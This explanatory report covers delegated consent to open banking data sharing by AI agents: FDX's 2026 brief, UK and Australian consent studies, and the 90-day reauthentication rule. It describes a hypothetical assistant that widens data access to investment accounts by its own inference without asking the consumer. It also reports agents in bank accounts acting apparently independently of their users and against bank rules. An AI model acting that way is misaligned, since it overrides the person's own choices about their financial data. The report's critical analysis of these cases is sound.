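# Letting AI agents give and withdraw consent to data sharing: lessons from open banking

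## What does it mean to let an AI agent consent to data sharing for someone?

Open banking is an arrangement in which a bank must or may share a customer's account data with another company at the customer's request. That company, the data recipient, is typically a budgeting app, a lender or a bookkeeping service. Open banking began in the UK in January 2018, when the competition authority required the nine biggest banks to open their systems to outside firms. The European Union's revised Payment Services Directive placed a similar duty on banks across the bloc, while in North America industry built most of the systems. Over 80 countries have some form of open banking, according to *Open Banking and Open Finance in the UK* (Murray and Buckenham, 2025), a research note for the UK's financial regulator.

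Usually, a person reads a data-sharing request on a screen and approves it. Software can now give that approval instead. The Financial Data Exchange (FDX), a non-profit that writes technical standards for data sharing in the US and Canada, examined this in an April 2026 exploration brief, *Agentic AI, Open Finance, & Technical Standards*. The brief defines an AI agent as an application that can take actions, such as using a website or requesting data from another company's systems, and that typically relies on a language model to decide its next step. Delegated consent means that such an agent grants, renews, changes or withdraws data permissions for a person.

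### One connection, from request to revocation

Before open banking, a budgeting app that needed data from a customer's current account would probably have asked for the customer's online banking password, logged in as the customer and copied the figures off the page, a practice called screen-scraping. Under open banking, the customer gives the password only to the bank, and the app gets the data through an API (application programming interface), a channel built for one program to request data from another. The screens the customer goes through in this process make up the consent flow. The company behind the UK standard, also called Open Banking, published guidelines in 2017 that split the flow into three stages. In 2018 Scott Logic, a software consultancy, went through them using real banks as examples.

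The app first tells the customer what information it wants, why, and for how long, and the customer opts in. The app then sends the bank a copy of that consent in the background, and the bank stores it with its own reference number. Open Banking's *Account Access Consents v3.1.2*, a page of the UK technical standard, bars the app from choosing the accounts in advance.

Next the app sends the customer to the bank, which confirms their identity, ideally with the same login they use for online banking. The app never sees the login details. The bank then shows the customer what they are about to share and asks for final approval. Under Open Banking's *Account and Transaction API Specification*, the customer chooses which accounts to share at this step but must accept or reject the rest of the request as a whole, because its terms are part of the agreement between customer and app, which the bank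 is not entitled to change. A customer who wants to share balances but not transactions cannot make that change at this point.

After the customer consents, the app obtains an access token, a string of characters that it sends with each request in place of a password. It first requests the list of approved accounts, then the data in them. The customer does not have to be present for any of this.

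In practice, the flows varied considerably between banks. Scott Logic connected accounts to Yolt, an app that shows several banks' accounts in one place, and found that Bank of Scotland set out the data request three times in slightly different forms. Starling Bank needed little more than a PIN and did not indicate how long the permission would last. The guidelines described the extra bank-side step as "positive friction", a deliberate slowing that makes people feel secure and in control. According to the research behind them, less technical customers wanted the separate step, while about a fifth of the market would have been happy to merge it with the login. Software that can complete the screens in seconds does not get the reassurance or the pause for thought that this friction gives a human reader.

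An app can lose access to a customer's data because its token expires or because the customer revokes permission. Open Banking's *Read/Write Data API Specification* tells banks to leave the underlying authorisation unchanged when a token expires, so the customer can restore the connection by reauthenticating, which means proving their identity to the bank again. For some years, UK customers had to do this every 90 days. Open Banking's *Customer Experience Guidelines* call for customers to be able to revoke permission in two places, a consent dashboard in the app that lists what they have agreed to there and a matching page at the bank that lists every company with access.

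Revoking consent stops new data from being shared but doesn't delete data already shared. FDX points out in its brief that a person who disconnects a bank from a payments app probably doesn't expect the app to delete the account number. It is harder to decide what an agent should be allowed to keep, because it may have worked months of transactions into summaries and a stored "memory" that it keeps using after its access token is revoked.

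### Consent, authentication and authorisation

Sharing bank data with an app can feel like a single step to the customer, but it involves three: consent, authentication and authorisation. One can be present when another is missing. Consent is the customer's agreement with the app about what to share and why. Authentication checks who someone is but doesn't establish what they agree to, and a thief with the right password can pass it. Authorisation is the bank's recorded permission for the data recipient to obtain specified data. It can outlast the customer's wish to share, as when someone stops using a budgeting app but never disconnects it.

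Separating these acts matters more once agents are involved, because a person can delegate some and keep the others. The slides for an FDX webinar of July 2026, *Agentic AI & Open Finance*, list what an AI might do in a data-sharing arrangement: suggest or decide the scope, give consent, authenticate, retrieve data, process it, and use it. Scope means which accounts and data a permission covers, for what purpose and for how long. An agent that only retrieves transactions within a scope the customer chose has modest power, but one that decides the scope has most of the power the consent flow was meant to reserve for the customer.

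Speakers at the webinar also wanted to keep consent separate from intent, which is looser. In the FDX (2026) recap, Ankit Agarwal of Skyfire, which builds identity and payment tools for agents, called mandates based on a consumer's intent "dubious" because the meaning blurs over a long conversation with an agent, and the consumer's understanding may no longer match that of the company receiving the data. Nate Soffio of the identity company Prove described a progression in which intent "graduates" to consent. For example, "I'd like to get a grip on my savings" is an intent. It doesn't name an account, a recipient or an end date, and someone or something has to supply all three before a bank can act on it.

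### How common this is in 2026

Open banking has become common in the UK. Open Banking (2026) reported more than 17.51 million live user connections in March, served by 145 authorised providers, and 36.04 million payments in January. The number of people is smaller because, as The Payments Association's *The state of open banking payments in the UK in 2026* explains, someone with accounts at several brands is counted once for each. Murray and Buckenham give 13.3 million active users for March 2025, but "active" covers anyone who made a single open banking payment, so the figure includes people who may never have shared account data with an app.

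In North America, more than 114 million accounts connect through FDX's standard, according to FDX's statement of April 2026. In November, Canada named FDX the technical standards body for its open banking scheme, as Sandle (2026) reported in *Canada gives open banking its rulebook as FDX becomes technical standards authority*.

AI money assistants followed within the year. On 15 May 2026, OpenAI began letting Pro subscribers in the US connect ChatGPT to their accounts at any of 12,000 financial institutions. More than 200 million people a month were already asking ChatGPT about money, according to OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026), though that figure gives little indication of how many would link a bank account. By November, US users on the free plan could connect their accounts too. *AI's Back Door to Finance* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude and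 Google's Gemini offer something similar in the US, and that in November Perplexity, an AI search company, and Plaid, which links apps to banks, brought AI-powered financial analysis to 17 European countries.

These products mostly read account data. OpenAI's help page *Finances in ChatGPT* rules out using the feature to move money, pay bills or change account settings. The customer still signs in through Plaid and chooses which accounts to connect. In open banking terms, ChatGPT is a data recipient here, like a very capable budgeting app. It does not decide for the user which other companies may see the data.

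### Three roles for an agent

FDX's brief classifies agents by their relation to the flow of data and warns that an agent may change roles within a single session.

An agent can be an API client. For example, a company that already has a bank's permission to collect transactions every night might replace its hand-written script with an agent that decides which accounts to query and how far back to go. The agent uses the same credentials, and the bank sees no difference. The customer's consent is also unchanged, even though an agent now acts under it.

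An agent can also use the customer's own login details. A person gives an assistant a bank username and password and asks it to "keep track of all my finances", and the assistant logs in and reads the pages. This is screen-scraping again, except that there may be no company behind it for the bank to hold to account. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in October that large US banks were already detecting outside agents in customer accounts, generally with the customer's permission and password but against the banks' own rules. Some of the agents appeared to act independently of their users' instructions. Mills's unnamed sources said that Morgan Stanley had begun blocking outside agents and that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi were restricting them. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not observed "rogue" agents on its platforms. One bank executive said it was hard to tell whether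 a customer had authorised an agent or whether it had got in by itself.

Delegated consent concerns the agent's role as consent manager, in which a person authorises it to manage their data connections by answering renewal requests and perhaps widening or ending a permission. The agent might be a feature of the budgeting app, a separate AI service the person has chosen, or a general assistant on their phone. FDX observes that the choice of operator matters for accountability. It also matters for loyalty, because an agent run by the budgeting app would be deciding on the app's own requests for more data.

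The number of agents doing this work today is hard to establish. In the call for input issued with its brief, FDX wrote that banks, financial technology firms and AI companies were already piloting or deploying agents in "various roles", but it gave no breakdown. By July FDX had received 30 written submissions totalling more than 500 pages, which it summarized as showing that the industry agreed on the problems but not the solutions. The open questions included when a human should be in the loop and how to record the authority a consumer has given an agent so that others can verify it.

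### "Keep it connected"

In the brief's hypothetical example of a consent manager, a consumer asks an AI assistant to connect a bank account to a financial app and "keep it connected". The assistant completes the first consent flow. Twelve months later, the permission comes up for renewal, and the assistant approves it without consulting the consumer. Six months after that, the app requests access to the consumer's investment accounts for a new feature. The assistant weighs the request against its understanding of the consumer's financial goals and approves that too. No one prompts the consumer at any stage, and the example ends three years after the original instruction.

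FDX also gives a version of this example in which the consumer personally completes the first consent flow, on 1 January, before handing the connection over to the assistant. The app in that version is a budgeting app, and the new feature is tax optimisation. That consumer has seen the terms on screen at least once, but the consumer who said "keep it connected" may never have seen them. The original request then has to be the only basis for everything the assistant does for three years.

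The renewal is the easier of the assistant's two decisions to defend. If the instruction meant anything, it meant that the connection should not lapse. Even so, a renewal date gives people an occasion to notice that they no longer use an app, and the assistant spends that occasion for them. The investment accounts are another matter. "It" was a link to a bank account, and no stretching of the phrase makes it cover a brokerage portfolio. The assistant got to its approval by inference from the person's goals. The inference may well be correct, since somebody who wants a lower tax bill might gladly have said yes. But people can want a lower tax bill and still not want a budgeting app to know what they own. (In the EU this request would also fall outside the open banking rules, which Nolan notes stop at payment accounts.)

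FDX does not declare either decision wrong. It says that one "yes" at the start of a relationship that lasts years may be too little, but that a prompt for every action would defeat the purpose of having an assistant and cause consent fatigue, in which people pay less attention or give up because they have to approve things too often. The remedies under discussion include time limits on the delegation and extra identity checks before high-risk actions. All of them depend on a written mandate to which the limits can be attached.

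The case raises two questions that the rest of the subject depends on. The first is what the person intended. The evidence is a short instruction, given before the new feature existed. FDX notes in its call for input that consent models generally assume an application that stays the same, a single well-defined purpose and a user who starts each action. None of these assumptions holds here. The second question, which FDX also raises, is whether an autonomous agent exercises the user's consent, its own, or that of the company operating it.

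If the assistant departs from what the person intended, the mistake may go unnoticed. The bank holds a valid authorisation and may not know that software completed it. The company behind the app has received the data it asked for, so it has no reason to complain. The assistant has already checked the request against its own picture of the person's goals, and a second check against the same picture would pass again. The person could open a dashboard and find the investment accounts listed there, but they handed the job over so they could stop thinking about it. Some of the companies that FDX consulted want agents to carry an identity signal, so that a bank can trace which agent acted and who operates it; others think existing contracts and registration are enough. Such a signal would show the bank that an agent had approved the request, but not whether the person would have approved it.

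## Do people understand what they agree to when they share bank data?

An assistant told to "keep it connected" has little to go on except the person's past behaviour. If the person has connected four apps in two years and never turned down a request, that record supports approving a fifth only if they knew what they were agreeing to. Research in the UK and Australia suggests that people usually understand what an app is for and why it needs their data, but know much less about how long the sharing lasts and what else the company may do with the data.

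### What users of finance apps had read

Just before open banking began in the UK, the Financial Services Consumer Panel, which represents consumers, commissioned the London School of Economics to study consent. Whitley and Pujadas (2018), in *Report on a study of how consumers currently consent*, surveyed 191 smartphone users who had never used an app that reads bank data. Their team also interviewed 50 people who did use such apps, individually or in focus groups.

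In the survey, 45.2% said they did not read the terms and conditions of services they used, and another 40.9% said they skimmed them. Of the 50 app users, 28 said they never read terms for anything, and 27 said they had not read the terms of the financial app they were using. People probably read even less than they report, since most feel they ought to read terms.

People who did not read the terms most often said they were too long (41.9%), followed by those who assumed the service would comply with the law (31.2%). Reading the terms did not seem to help much, as 77% of survey participants said they did not feel informed when they read them.

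Whitley and Pujadas tested people's understanding with a timed exercise. Participants read an extract from the terms of "FMA", a fictional app, and then answered questions about three statements. They could reread the extract before answering.

| Statement about the app | Correct after first reading | Went back to the text | Correct after going back |
|---|---|---|---|
| It guarantees that the app is safe | 17.2% | 41.4% | 7.0% |
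| It can advertise unrelated services without identifying them | 36.6% | 40.3% | 23.1% |
| It will notify users of changed terms and let them review these before accepting | 51.6% | 31.7% | 22% |

If the choice was simply true or false, guessing would have got about half of the answers right, so a score of 17.2% would mean that most people held a definite wrong belief about safety. The last column is harder to interpret because the table gives it as the percentage of those who went back who then answered correctly, but Whitley and Pujadas describe the 7% in their conclusions as a share of all participants. The column also doesn't show that a second reading made people worse, because those who went back had presumably found the question difficult.

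### What they missed

In the interviews, most of the app users knew that the app needed their data to do its main job, but not all did. One user of a banking app told the interviewer that they would not share financial data with anyone. When the interviewer asked about the app they already had, they said, "I wouldn't consent that." Another user knew that a savings app looked at her transactions but did not know where it stored them.

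Participants understood less about secondary uses, meaning anything a company does with the data beyond providing the service. They were familiar with targeted advertising, and 31 of the 50 named it as a fair use. Far fewer had thought about companies combining many customers' data and selling what they learned from it. Few, if any, fully understood that such analysis could lead to higher prices for some customers or to poor recommendations.

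In one focus group, the moderator asked three participants about possible uses of their bank data. They were relaxed about the app offering them products but doubtful about it selling data. When the moderator raised charging different customers different prices, one said, "That's a no from me," and another wondered whether it was legal. They were working out their views during the discussion, well after they had given their consent.

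Carelessness explains only part of this, because reading the documents would often not have helped. The LSE team also analysed the privacy notices of 19 companies in the field, including credit bureaus, accountancy services and personal finance apps. About 42% said that they shared aggregated data with advertisers or sold it to them, but only 10% explained how they made money from advertising. Around a third mentioned sharing or selling aggregated or statistical information without saying what it would include.

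### How far the LSE results can be stretched

The people in this study should have understood what they were agreeing to better than most. The app users were early adopters who all had at least A-levels or an equivalent. Most had a degree, and several worked or studied in finance or technology. Whitley and Pujadas argue that if consent was poorly informed in this group, the same is probably true of the wider population.

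That seems true of people's ability to understand the terms, but less clearly true of how much care they take. Many participants were students, and some said they had little to lose. One said a hacker would find only "groceries and food" in his transactions. Somebody with a mortgage and a pension might read the terms more closely.

A more serious limitation of the timed exercise is that the researchers adapted its text from Facebook's terms and that nobody taking part was about to share bank data. The exercise shows that people struggle with this kind of document, but not how many users of a budgeting app would fail a test on that app's terms.

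The study also came too early to test open banking. Its apps mostly used screen-scraping and asked customers to accept a long set of terms. An open banking consent flow shows the main points in a short list on the screen, which someone who ignores the terms and conditions might still take in.

### A simpler consent screen in Australia

Australia's Consumer Data Right, the law that lets people share their bank and energy data, requires consent to be informed, voluntary, specific and limited in time. The Data Standards Body's *Consent Review Research Report (Q3 2022, R1-3)* (2023) covers three rounds of research with 290 people, who took part in interviews, surveys and tasks using a mock-up of a personal finance service. The researchers wanted to find out whether the government could simplify the consent flow without leaving people less informed or less in control.

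Under the existing rules, people had to select each type of data, even when the service could not work without it. The simplified version marked the necessary data as required and removed the selection step. It also combined permission to collect the data with permission to use it, and moved the instructions for withdrawing consent out of the consent flow.

To compare the versions, the researchers calculated a Consent Score out of 100. It combines measures of how people interacted with the screens, what they understood and how they felt about them. These measures feed into three parts, and the total is the average of those parts. The existing flow scored 62.21, the average of 63.32, 74.10 and 49.21.

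| Part of the score | Existing flow (round 1) | Simplified flow (round 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Empowering and voluntary | 63.32 | 52.81 |
| Informed and comprehensible | 74.10 | 66.31 |
| Trustworthy | 49.21 | 45.49 |
| Total | 62.21 | 54.87 |

The total fell by just over seven points, but most of the differences between the rounds were not statistically significant. The only significant differences were in two of the measures that make up the parts. The interaction measure within "empowering and voluntary" fell sharply, and the subjective measure within "informed and comprehensible" fell by less. The researchers attributed the second fall to the missing withdrawal instructions and to a screen that showed several different durations.

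The interaction score included credit for actively selecting data, so removing that step automatically caused the large fall. The Data Standards Body argues that the old step was often a "false choice", because anyone who left a required box empty could not continue. On that view, the simplified flow took away no real control, and the lower score is more realistic because ticking boxes had made people look more in control than they were.

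If all five boxes were compulsory, the user made only one decision, which was whether to use the service at all. Someone who later reads the record could mistake the five ticks for five decisions.

The evidence doesn't quite support the Data Standards Body's conclusion that simplification would not meaningfully affect comprehension, empowerment or trust. All three parts of the score went down, and a difference that isn't statistically significant may be due to chance or may be real but too small for the study to detect. A safer conclusion is that, apart from the fall in the subjective measure, the study found no clear loss of understanding from the simpler design.

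The interviews suggest that people understood the basic exchange. Most could work out why a budgeting service needed particular types of data and saw that sharing less would make the service less useful. They were much less clear about de-identification, in which a company removes identifying details and keeps the rest of the data, and most did not mention any risk in it. The LSE team found something similar about secondary uses.

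Few participants brought up control over individual types of data on their own, but many said they wanted it when asked. Participants also disagreed about how long a permission should last. Some expected the company to choose a suitable period, while others were comfortable with the suggested period but still wanted to choose for themselves. The consent record would not show any of these differences.

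### What people remember afterwards

When a permission runs for a year, it matters more that people remember months later what they agreed to than that they understood the screen while it was open. Under the Data Standards Body's method for testing this, researchers ask people what they agreed to, sometimes straight after the consent flow and sometimes days or months later, and mark each answer as a pass or a fail.

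There are up to nine things to recall:

- which organisation the data comes from
- which company receives it
- why the person is sharing it
- what type of data they are sharing
- how long the sharing lasts
- the risks of sharing
- the consequences of not sharing
- how to manage or stop the sharing
- what happens to the data afterwards

When a permission lasted 12 months, the answer "a year" passed, while "6 months" and "Until I say otherwise" failed. When participants were asked about the purpose, "To track and manage my budget" passed, but "So others could access it" failed. Some of the marking was generous. One participant passed the question about risks by saying that the app had assured them there were none, although a plain "No risks" counted as a fail.

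The researchers label one of their published examples as average, with five passes out of eight. This person knew that the data came from their bank accounts and went to a budgeting app, and could name the main types of data. They gave the purpose only as "Use the app" and thought the sharing would last until they deleted the app. They were also wrong about how to stop it, a problem that withdrawal studies examine more closely. One example can't show how common these mistakes are, but the Data Standards Body lists the mistake about duration among its common findings. People remembered that the sharing was for a limited time but not that the limit was 12 months.

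Purpose and duration are two of the things an agent most needs to know when a permission comes up for renewal. If someone approved a 12-month permission thinking it was open-ended, the bank's record would show only the 12 months, and an agent might take that as a limit they had chosen. Someone who remembered agreeing to six months would have the same entry in the record, but would be surprised to find the connection still running in month seven.

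### When somebody else taps "allow"

More recent research outside open banking has had similar results. In an experiment on parental consent for a children's learning app, *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows* (2026) found a persistent gap between what people agreed to and what they could show they understood.

*(Mis-)Informed Consent* (2026) studied people with limited literacy, a group almost entirely missing from the LSE research. The researchers showed participants the privacy policy of a real finance app, which was in English. Only two people (5.9%) could read, understand and explain it. Another seven could read it but not understand it.

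These participants knew that apps could misuse their data. Several called data-collecting apps a fraud, and one described lenders who get into a borrower's contact list and "call your cousins and annoy you". Yet 28 of them could not recall seeing an app ask for permission. Some may have tapped through a request and forgotten it. Eight relied on relatives or shopkeepers to install their apps, and because the requests usually appeared during set-up, these participants never saw them.

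This is already a kind of delegated consent, without any AI. The phone would record that someone had granted permission, but not that the shopkeeper had tapped the button or whether the owner had asked for anything more than a working app. An assistant that later inferred the owner's wishes from those permissions would be relying on the shopkeeper's choices.

### Can people rely on regulators and reviews instead?

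However, people often agree to things they haven't read, and this isn't necessarily foolish. They may trust the regulator to keep out dishonest companies, or other customers to complain if something goes wrong. If that trust is sensible, their consent might be good even though they would fail a test on the terms.

Many people do seem to decide this way. In the LSE survey, 28.6% said they read reviews before accepting terms. One of the app users did not expect anything "particularly exotic" from a UK financial services website. In Australia, the Data Standards Body's *Behavioural archetypes* sorts research participants into four types by their attitude to data sharing. The same body's *Assurance seeker* puts 48.5% of them in the type that values familiarity and outside support. According to the Data Standards Body, explaining the government's role and the protections for their data reassures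 these people. They also like to read additional information, though.

People often don't know what protection they have when they share bank data. The Financial Consumer Agency of Canada's *Open Banking and Consumer Protection* (2023) reports a survey of 5,470 adults, carried out before Canada had an open banking scheme. Only 18% knew that they did not have the same protections with a financial technology company as with a bank. Another 32% thought the protections were the same, and 51% weren't sure. Some did not realise what kind of company they were dealing with, since 36% had used a financial technology service but only 23% had heard of "fintech".

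British users in 2017 also trusted rules that had gaps. Companies needed authorisation to read account data through open banking, but Whitley and Pujadas found that not all of them had to follow the regulator's principles on treating customers fairly. LSE credits the study with helping to improve protections, so users today have more reason for trust than the people in the study had.

Reputation is also only partly useful as a guide. Reviews can show whether an app works and whether customers have had obvious problems, but reviewers are unlikely to know if a company sells insights from their transactions. One LSE interviewee was reassured because the banks "didn't seem to have an issue" with an app. Apps of that kind typically relied on screen-scraping, so the banks' silence did not mean that they had checked the app. Others assumed that all terms were much the same, but the 19 privacy notices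 differed: some companies said they shared aggregated data with advertisers or sold it to them, and others did not.

Even perfect regulation would settle only what a company is allowed to do, not what a particular customer wants. One LSE interviewee preferred to pay $3 a month for an app that didn't use targeted advertising, while others found targeted advertising helpful. Both kinds of app can be lawful and well reviewed. It may be sensible for a person to choose an app by relying on regulators and reviews, but a choice made that way gives an agent very little information for making the next one.

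### What an agent can learn from past approvals

People generally understood the main service, so an agent can treat a past approval for a budgeting app as fair evidence that the person wanted help with budgeting at the time. The approval is weaker evidence that they wanted the sharing to last 12 months, and weaker still that they were happy with everything in the terms.

People sometimes approve data sharing they aren't comfortable with because they want the service. One LSE interviewee disliked the way an app moved his data onto its servers, but he was short of time and went ahead anyway. In the survey, 40.9% said they would probably install an app they wanted even if they disagreed with its terms or found them unclear. An agent that takes such approvals as evidence that someone is relaxed about privacy will tend to share too much.

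The interviews also led some users to reconsider. By the end, one said he would probably delete his app, and some others were considering closing their accounts. Their permissions remained valid until they did so. These users had spent part of an hour thinking about what they had agreed to, while the apps themselves had not changed. An agent trying to work out what a person wants would find only the original approval in the record, and it is not obvious whether that approval or the second thoughts should count for more.

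The accounts people leave out may show more about their limits than a tick in a compulsory box. One interviewee connected an account she used for basic expenses but deliberately kept back the one she used to pay tuition and rent. An agent would have to be careful when interpreting such omissions, because not every app could connect every type of account. A missing pension might mean that the person wanted to keep it private, or only that the app didn't support pensions.

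In FDX's example, by the time the budgeting app requests access to the investment accounts, the history contains the consumer's original approval and a renewal that the assistant approved by itself. The original approval shows that the consumer once wanted a budgeting app to see a bank account, but the renewal records only the assistant's guess about what the consumer wanted. If the log doesn't record who made each decision, the assistant may count that guess as a second approval from the consumer.

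## What happened when people had to renew consent every 90 days?

The assistant in FDX's example renews a permission by itself, which open banking customers in the UK and the EU used to do by hand. For several years they had to prove their identity to the bank again every 90 days, or the app lost access to their data. Apps lost many customers at this point, though nobody established how many of them had wanted to leave. In 2021 the UK regulator decided to change the rule.

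### How the rule worked

The 90-day rule came from technical standards under the EU's revised Payment Services Directive. These require "strong customer authentication", which means proving one's identity with at least two different credentials, such as a password and a code sent to a phone. In principle, customers had to do this every time they looked at a payment account online, whether directly or through an app. Article 10 of the standards relaxed this requirement by letting banks skip the check for the balance and the last 90 days of transactions, as long as the customer had completed it within the past 90 days.

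Open Banking's *Reducing the negative impact of 90 days re-authentication*, an options paper with data up to July 2019, explains that each app had a separate 90-day period at each bank, so someone who connected two apps to accounts at three banks had six renewals to make. Making a payment didn't restart the period, even if the customer authenticated to do it. The 90-day limit applied even if the customer had agreed to share data for a year or longer.

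The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator, said in guidance that Open Banking quotes that the periodic check was there "to prompt customers to reassess whether they still wish to consent". Authentication is an odd way to do this, because a customer can complete it without thinking about the app. But the rule did guarantee that customers were interrupted, and that the sharing stopped if they did nothing.

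Under the first version of the UK standard, apps had no separate way to renew consent, so they asked for a new consent every time. Open Banking estimated that about 2.3 million of the 4.2 million consents customers authorised under that version were really renewals. Anyone using approvals from that period to judge how willing people were to share data would count many decisions more than once.

### How many customers apps lost

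The lowest estimate comes from one provider, which told Open Banking that it lost about 13% of its active customers every 90 days. It also estimated that the rule broke around 30% of its connections, compared with screen-scraping, which needed no renewal. Both figures can be right, because a customer who renews at one bank but forgets another loses a connection but still uses the app.

Other estimates are higher. Duncan's *FCA 90-day rule change ‘huge win’ for Open Banking industry* (2021) reported that a trade association had told the FCA that companies were losing around 20% to 40% of customers at the 90-day mark. In The Paypers' *The detrimental impact of SCA and 90-day reauthentication*, Ghela Boskovich of the Financial Data and Technology Association (FDATA), which lobbies for companies that use open banking, gave a range of 13% to 65%, depending on the type of business. FDATA's members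 had compiled the data in mid-2020. Wilson, who was head of policy at TrueLayer, which sells open banking connections, wrote in *Explaining changes to the 90 day rule for open banking access* (2022) that many businesses reported average losses above 50%.

All of these companies wanted the rule removed. Their numbers could still be right, since they were the ones who could see customers disappearing from their apps. But companies with small losses had less reason to send figures to a regulator, and none of these accounts specifies exactly when a customer counted as lost. The 13% figure has a clear unit and period, though it covers only one company.

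Even the lowest rate adds up over a year. Suppose an app starts with 100 customers, loses 13% of those remaining at each renewal and wins none back. It has 87 customers after the first renewal and about 76 after the second.

| Loss at each renewal | Left after 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 (about a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 87 | 76 | 66 | 57 |
| 20% | 80 | 64 | 51 | 41 |
| 40% | 60 | 36 | 22 | 13 |

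The loss rate probably doesn't stay constant. People who have little use for an app are likely to leave at the first renewal, so those who remain are more committed. At the extreme, an app that loses 20% at the first renewal and nobody afterwards still has 80 of its 100 customers at the end of the year, nearly twice as many as the table shows. Consent fatigue would have the opposite effect, making people less willing to renew each time. None of the published figures track the same customers through several renewals, so we can't tell which effect was stronger.

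### Who wanted to stop?

eMarketer's *UK regulator streamlines open banking by axing 90-day re-authentication mandate*, citing the news site AltFi, described over 50% of open banking users as "opting to quit" because of the rule. The figures don't support the word "opting". A customer who had lost interest in the app, one who missed the email and one whose bank's system failed halfway through the renewal would all look the same in the data. Each had a permission that ran out on day 90.

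Officials suspected that many of these people had not meant to leave. Curinos' *FCA to overturn 90-day Open Banking quagmire* quotes the UK business department's view that the rule "appears to cause attrition even among engaged consumers". The best evidence for this is one provider's data in Boskovich's article, which show that 32.7% of users did not reauthenticate after day 90, but more than half of them logged in to the app after that date. Of the users who did renew, only 40% did so at day 90, and the rest reconnected later.

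Out of every 100 users, about 27 renewed on time, 40 renewed late and 33 did not renew. Roughly half of those 33, at least 16, still opened the app. The rest, about 16 in 100 users, neither renewed nor returned. Boskovich concludes that people who logged in without renewing still wanted the service and that the hassle of renewal, or a failure at the bank, had cut them off. This is probably true of most of them, although some may have logged in to close their accounts or find out why the app had stopped working.

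A survey for Open Banking suggests that other lapsed users had lost interest. Marketing Means' *TPP Customer Survey 2021* (2021) screened just over 4,000 people to find users of nine budgeting and savings apps. When asked how likely they were to continue using their app, 61% of current users gave a score of 8 or more out of 10, compared with 6% of lapsed users. Lapsed users were also less likely to have found the app very easy to set up.

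However, the main sample included only about 60 lapsed users, and no survey question covered whether a missed renewal had ended their use. Someone who left because they were annoyed at being sent back to the bank a third time might give the same low score as someone who never liked the app. Boskovich's provider also counted everyone who reached day 90, while Marketing Means counted people who already described themselves as former users.

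A company could have settled much of this with an experiment that gave a random half of its customers a one-tap renewal and sent the other half to their bank to renew. If 30% dropped out at the bank and 10% with one tap, about 20 customers in every 100 would have left because of having to go to the bank. Even the other 10 would include some who never saw the message. Open Banking acknowledged in its paper that it had no customer research on the 90-day step, and argued from general evidence that people abandon online processes when companies add steps or delays.

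### What the FCA changed

The FCA published its decision in November 2021. Under the new rules, a bank could authenticate the customer just once, when they first connected an app. The app would then have to ask the customer at least every 90 days whether they still agreed to share their data. Customers would therefore renew access by giving consent to the app instead of authenticating with the bank.

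Wilson illustrates the difference with a loyalty scheme that reads a customer's transactions at several banks to award points. Under the old rule, the scheme sent the customer to each bank in turn, which took about ten minutes. Under the new one, the customer confirms all the connections on a single screen in less than a minute. These times are Wilson's illustration, not measurements. The scheme must stop collecting data if the customer says no or doesn't answer, but if the customer doesn't answer, it may keep sending prompts and start again once the customer agrees.

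The default therefore survived the reform, but it now depended on the app's provider instead of the bank. Previously, the bank's access token expired after 90 days and locked the app out. In the design Wilson expected, the new tokens have no expiry date, and the app doesn't have to tell the bank whether the customer has reconfirmed. The provider now asks customers to reconfirm and benefits when they do. If it kept collecting data after getting no reply, the bank might not notice.

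According to the FCA's *Regulator Assessment* (2021), only three of the 90 respondents to the consultation opposed removing the 90-day reauthentication, and two thought the change didn't go far enough. The FCA estimated that adapting to the change would cost firms about £3.3 million in one-off IT and project work. It did not put a value on the benefits because it knew of no data that would let it predict how far customer losses would fall.

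The change came into effect on 26 March 2022. Banks didn't have to adopt it, but the FCA's *Strong Customer Authentication* guidance strongly encouraged them to, aiming for widespread adoption by 30 September. *SCA-RTS*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, adds that the FCA left open the option of making it compulsory. The FCA's *PS21/19* (2021) announcement gave apps four months to start asking customers to reconfirm consent, but the FCA later said it would not object to delays until the end of September if banks were still authenticating customers every 90 days.

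Published renewal rates from after the change are hard to find. They would show how many people decline to renew consent when renewing is easy. Open banking has grown, and the FCA now counts over 16 million active users, but that total includes people who only make payments, so we can't tell from it whether the reform kept people connected.

### The EU's longer interval

The EU kept the bank's check but made it less frequent. In autumn 2021, the European Banking Authority consulted on changes meant to make authentication less intrusive for people who use account information apps (Bird & Bird, *EBA consults on changes to strong customer authentication*, 2021). The resulting amendment, Commission Delegated Regulation 2022/2360, doubled the interval to 180 days from July 2023. Finologee, which sells compliance software, expects most of the planned Payment Services Regulation to apply 21 months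 after it enters into force, which would be 2028 at the earliest.

With a 180-day interval, customers have to renew consent twice a year instead of four times. If the loss at each renewal stayed the same, an app losing 13% each time would have 76 of its 100 customers left after a year instead of 57. An app losing 40% each time would have 36 left instead of 13.

FDATA wanted the EU to go further. In its *Response to public hearing on the Consultation paper*, FDATA asked the regulator to make clear that customers needed to authenticate only when they were present and requesting data through the app. An app that collected data in the background would then never have triggered the check, even though customers are most likely to have forgotten about those connections.

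The UK rules may soon change again. In the *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026), published in July, the government repeated its commitment to revoke the regulations on strong customer authentication so that the FCA can write more flexible rules. It also asked whether the provisions on authentication and consent need updating for AI agents that make payments.

### Reminders that do not cut anyone off

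Australia's rules let a consent last up to 12 months but required a notice every 90 days to remind people that they were sharing data. The notice prompted people to reconsider, but their consent did not lapse if they ignored it.

Data61's *Consumer Data Standards* (2019), a study by the data arm of Australia's national science agency, tested such a notice on ten people using a mock-up of a budgeting app. Most dismissed it and saw little use in it. Two said it would be useful, though they compared it to a software update. More worrying for anyone who relies on a record of clicks, two people thought they had renewed their consent by pressing "I understand, continue", when they had only closed a message.

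In the researchers' scenarios, participants were actively using the app, so a reminder seemed pointless. Data61 recommended sending the notice only to people who had not used the service for 90 days. It also acknowledged that its scenarios in this round had biased some of the results.

People were more receptive when the 12 months were nearly up. Participants expected a warning a month before the permission expired and another a week before. In the second round, all ten found it straightforward to complete a simplified renewal at the app and then the bank, and none minded renewing separately with each bank. But they were trying a prototype once, not dealing with six real renewals every 90 days. They also assumed that the renewal covered the same data as before, and they were willing to confirm because they were happy with the app. Some wanted to choose a longer period next time to avoid renewing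 again in a year.

The Data Standards Body viewed reminders more favourably in its 2022 research. It found that people valued them and felt more in control because of them, but warned that a rigid schedule could tire people as they connected more services. Notices that gave people nothing to do could frustrate them and make them disengage. The Data Standards Body suggested letting companies combine several reminders into one and requiring every reminder to include a way to review current permissions.

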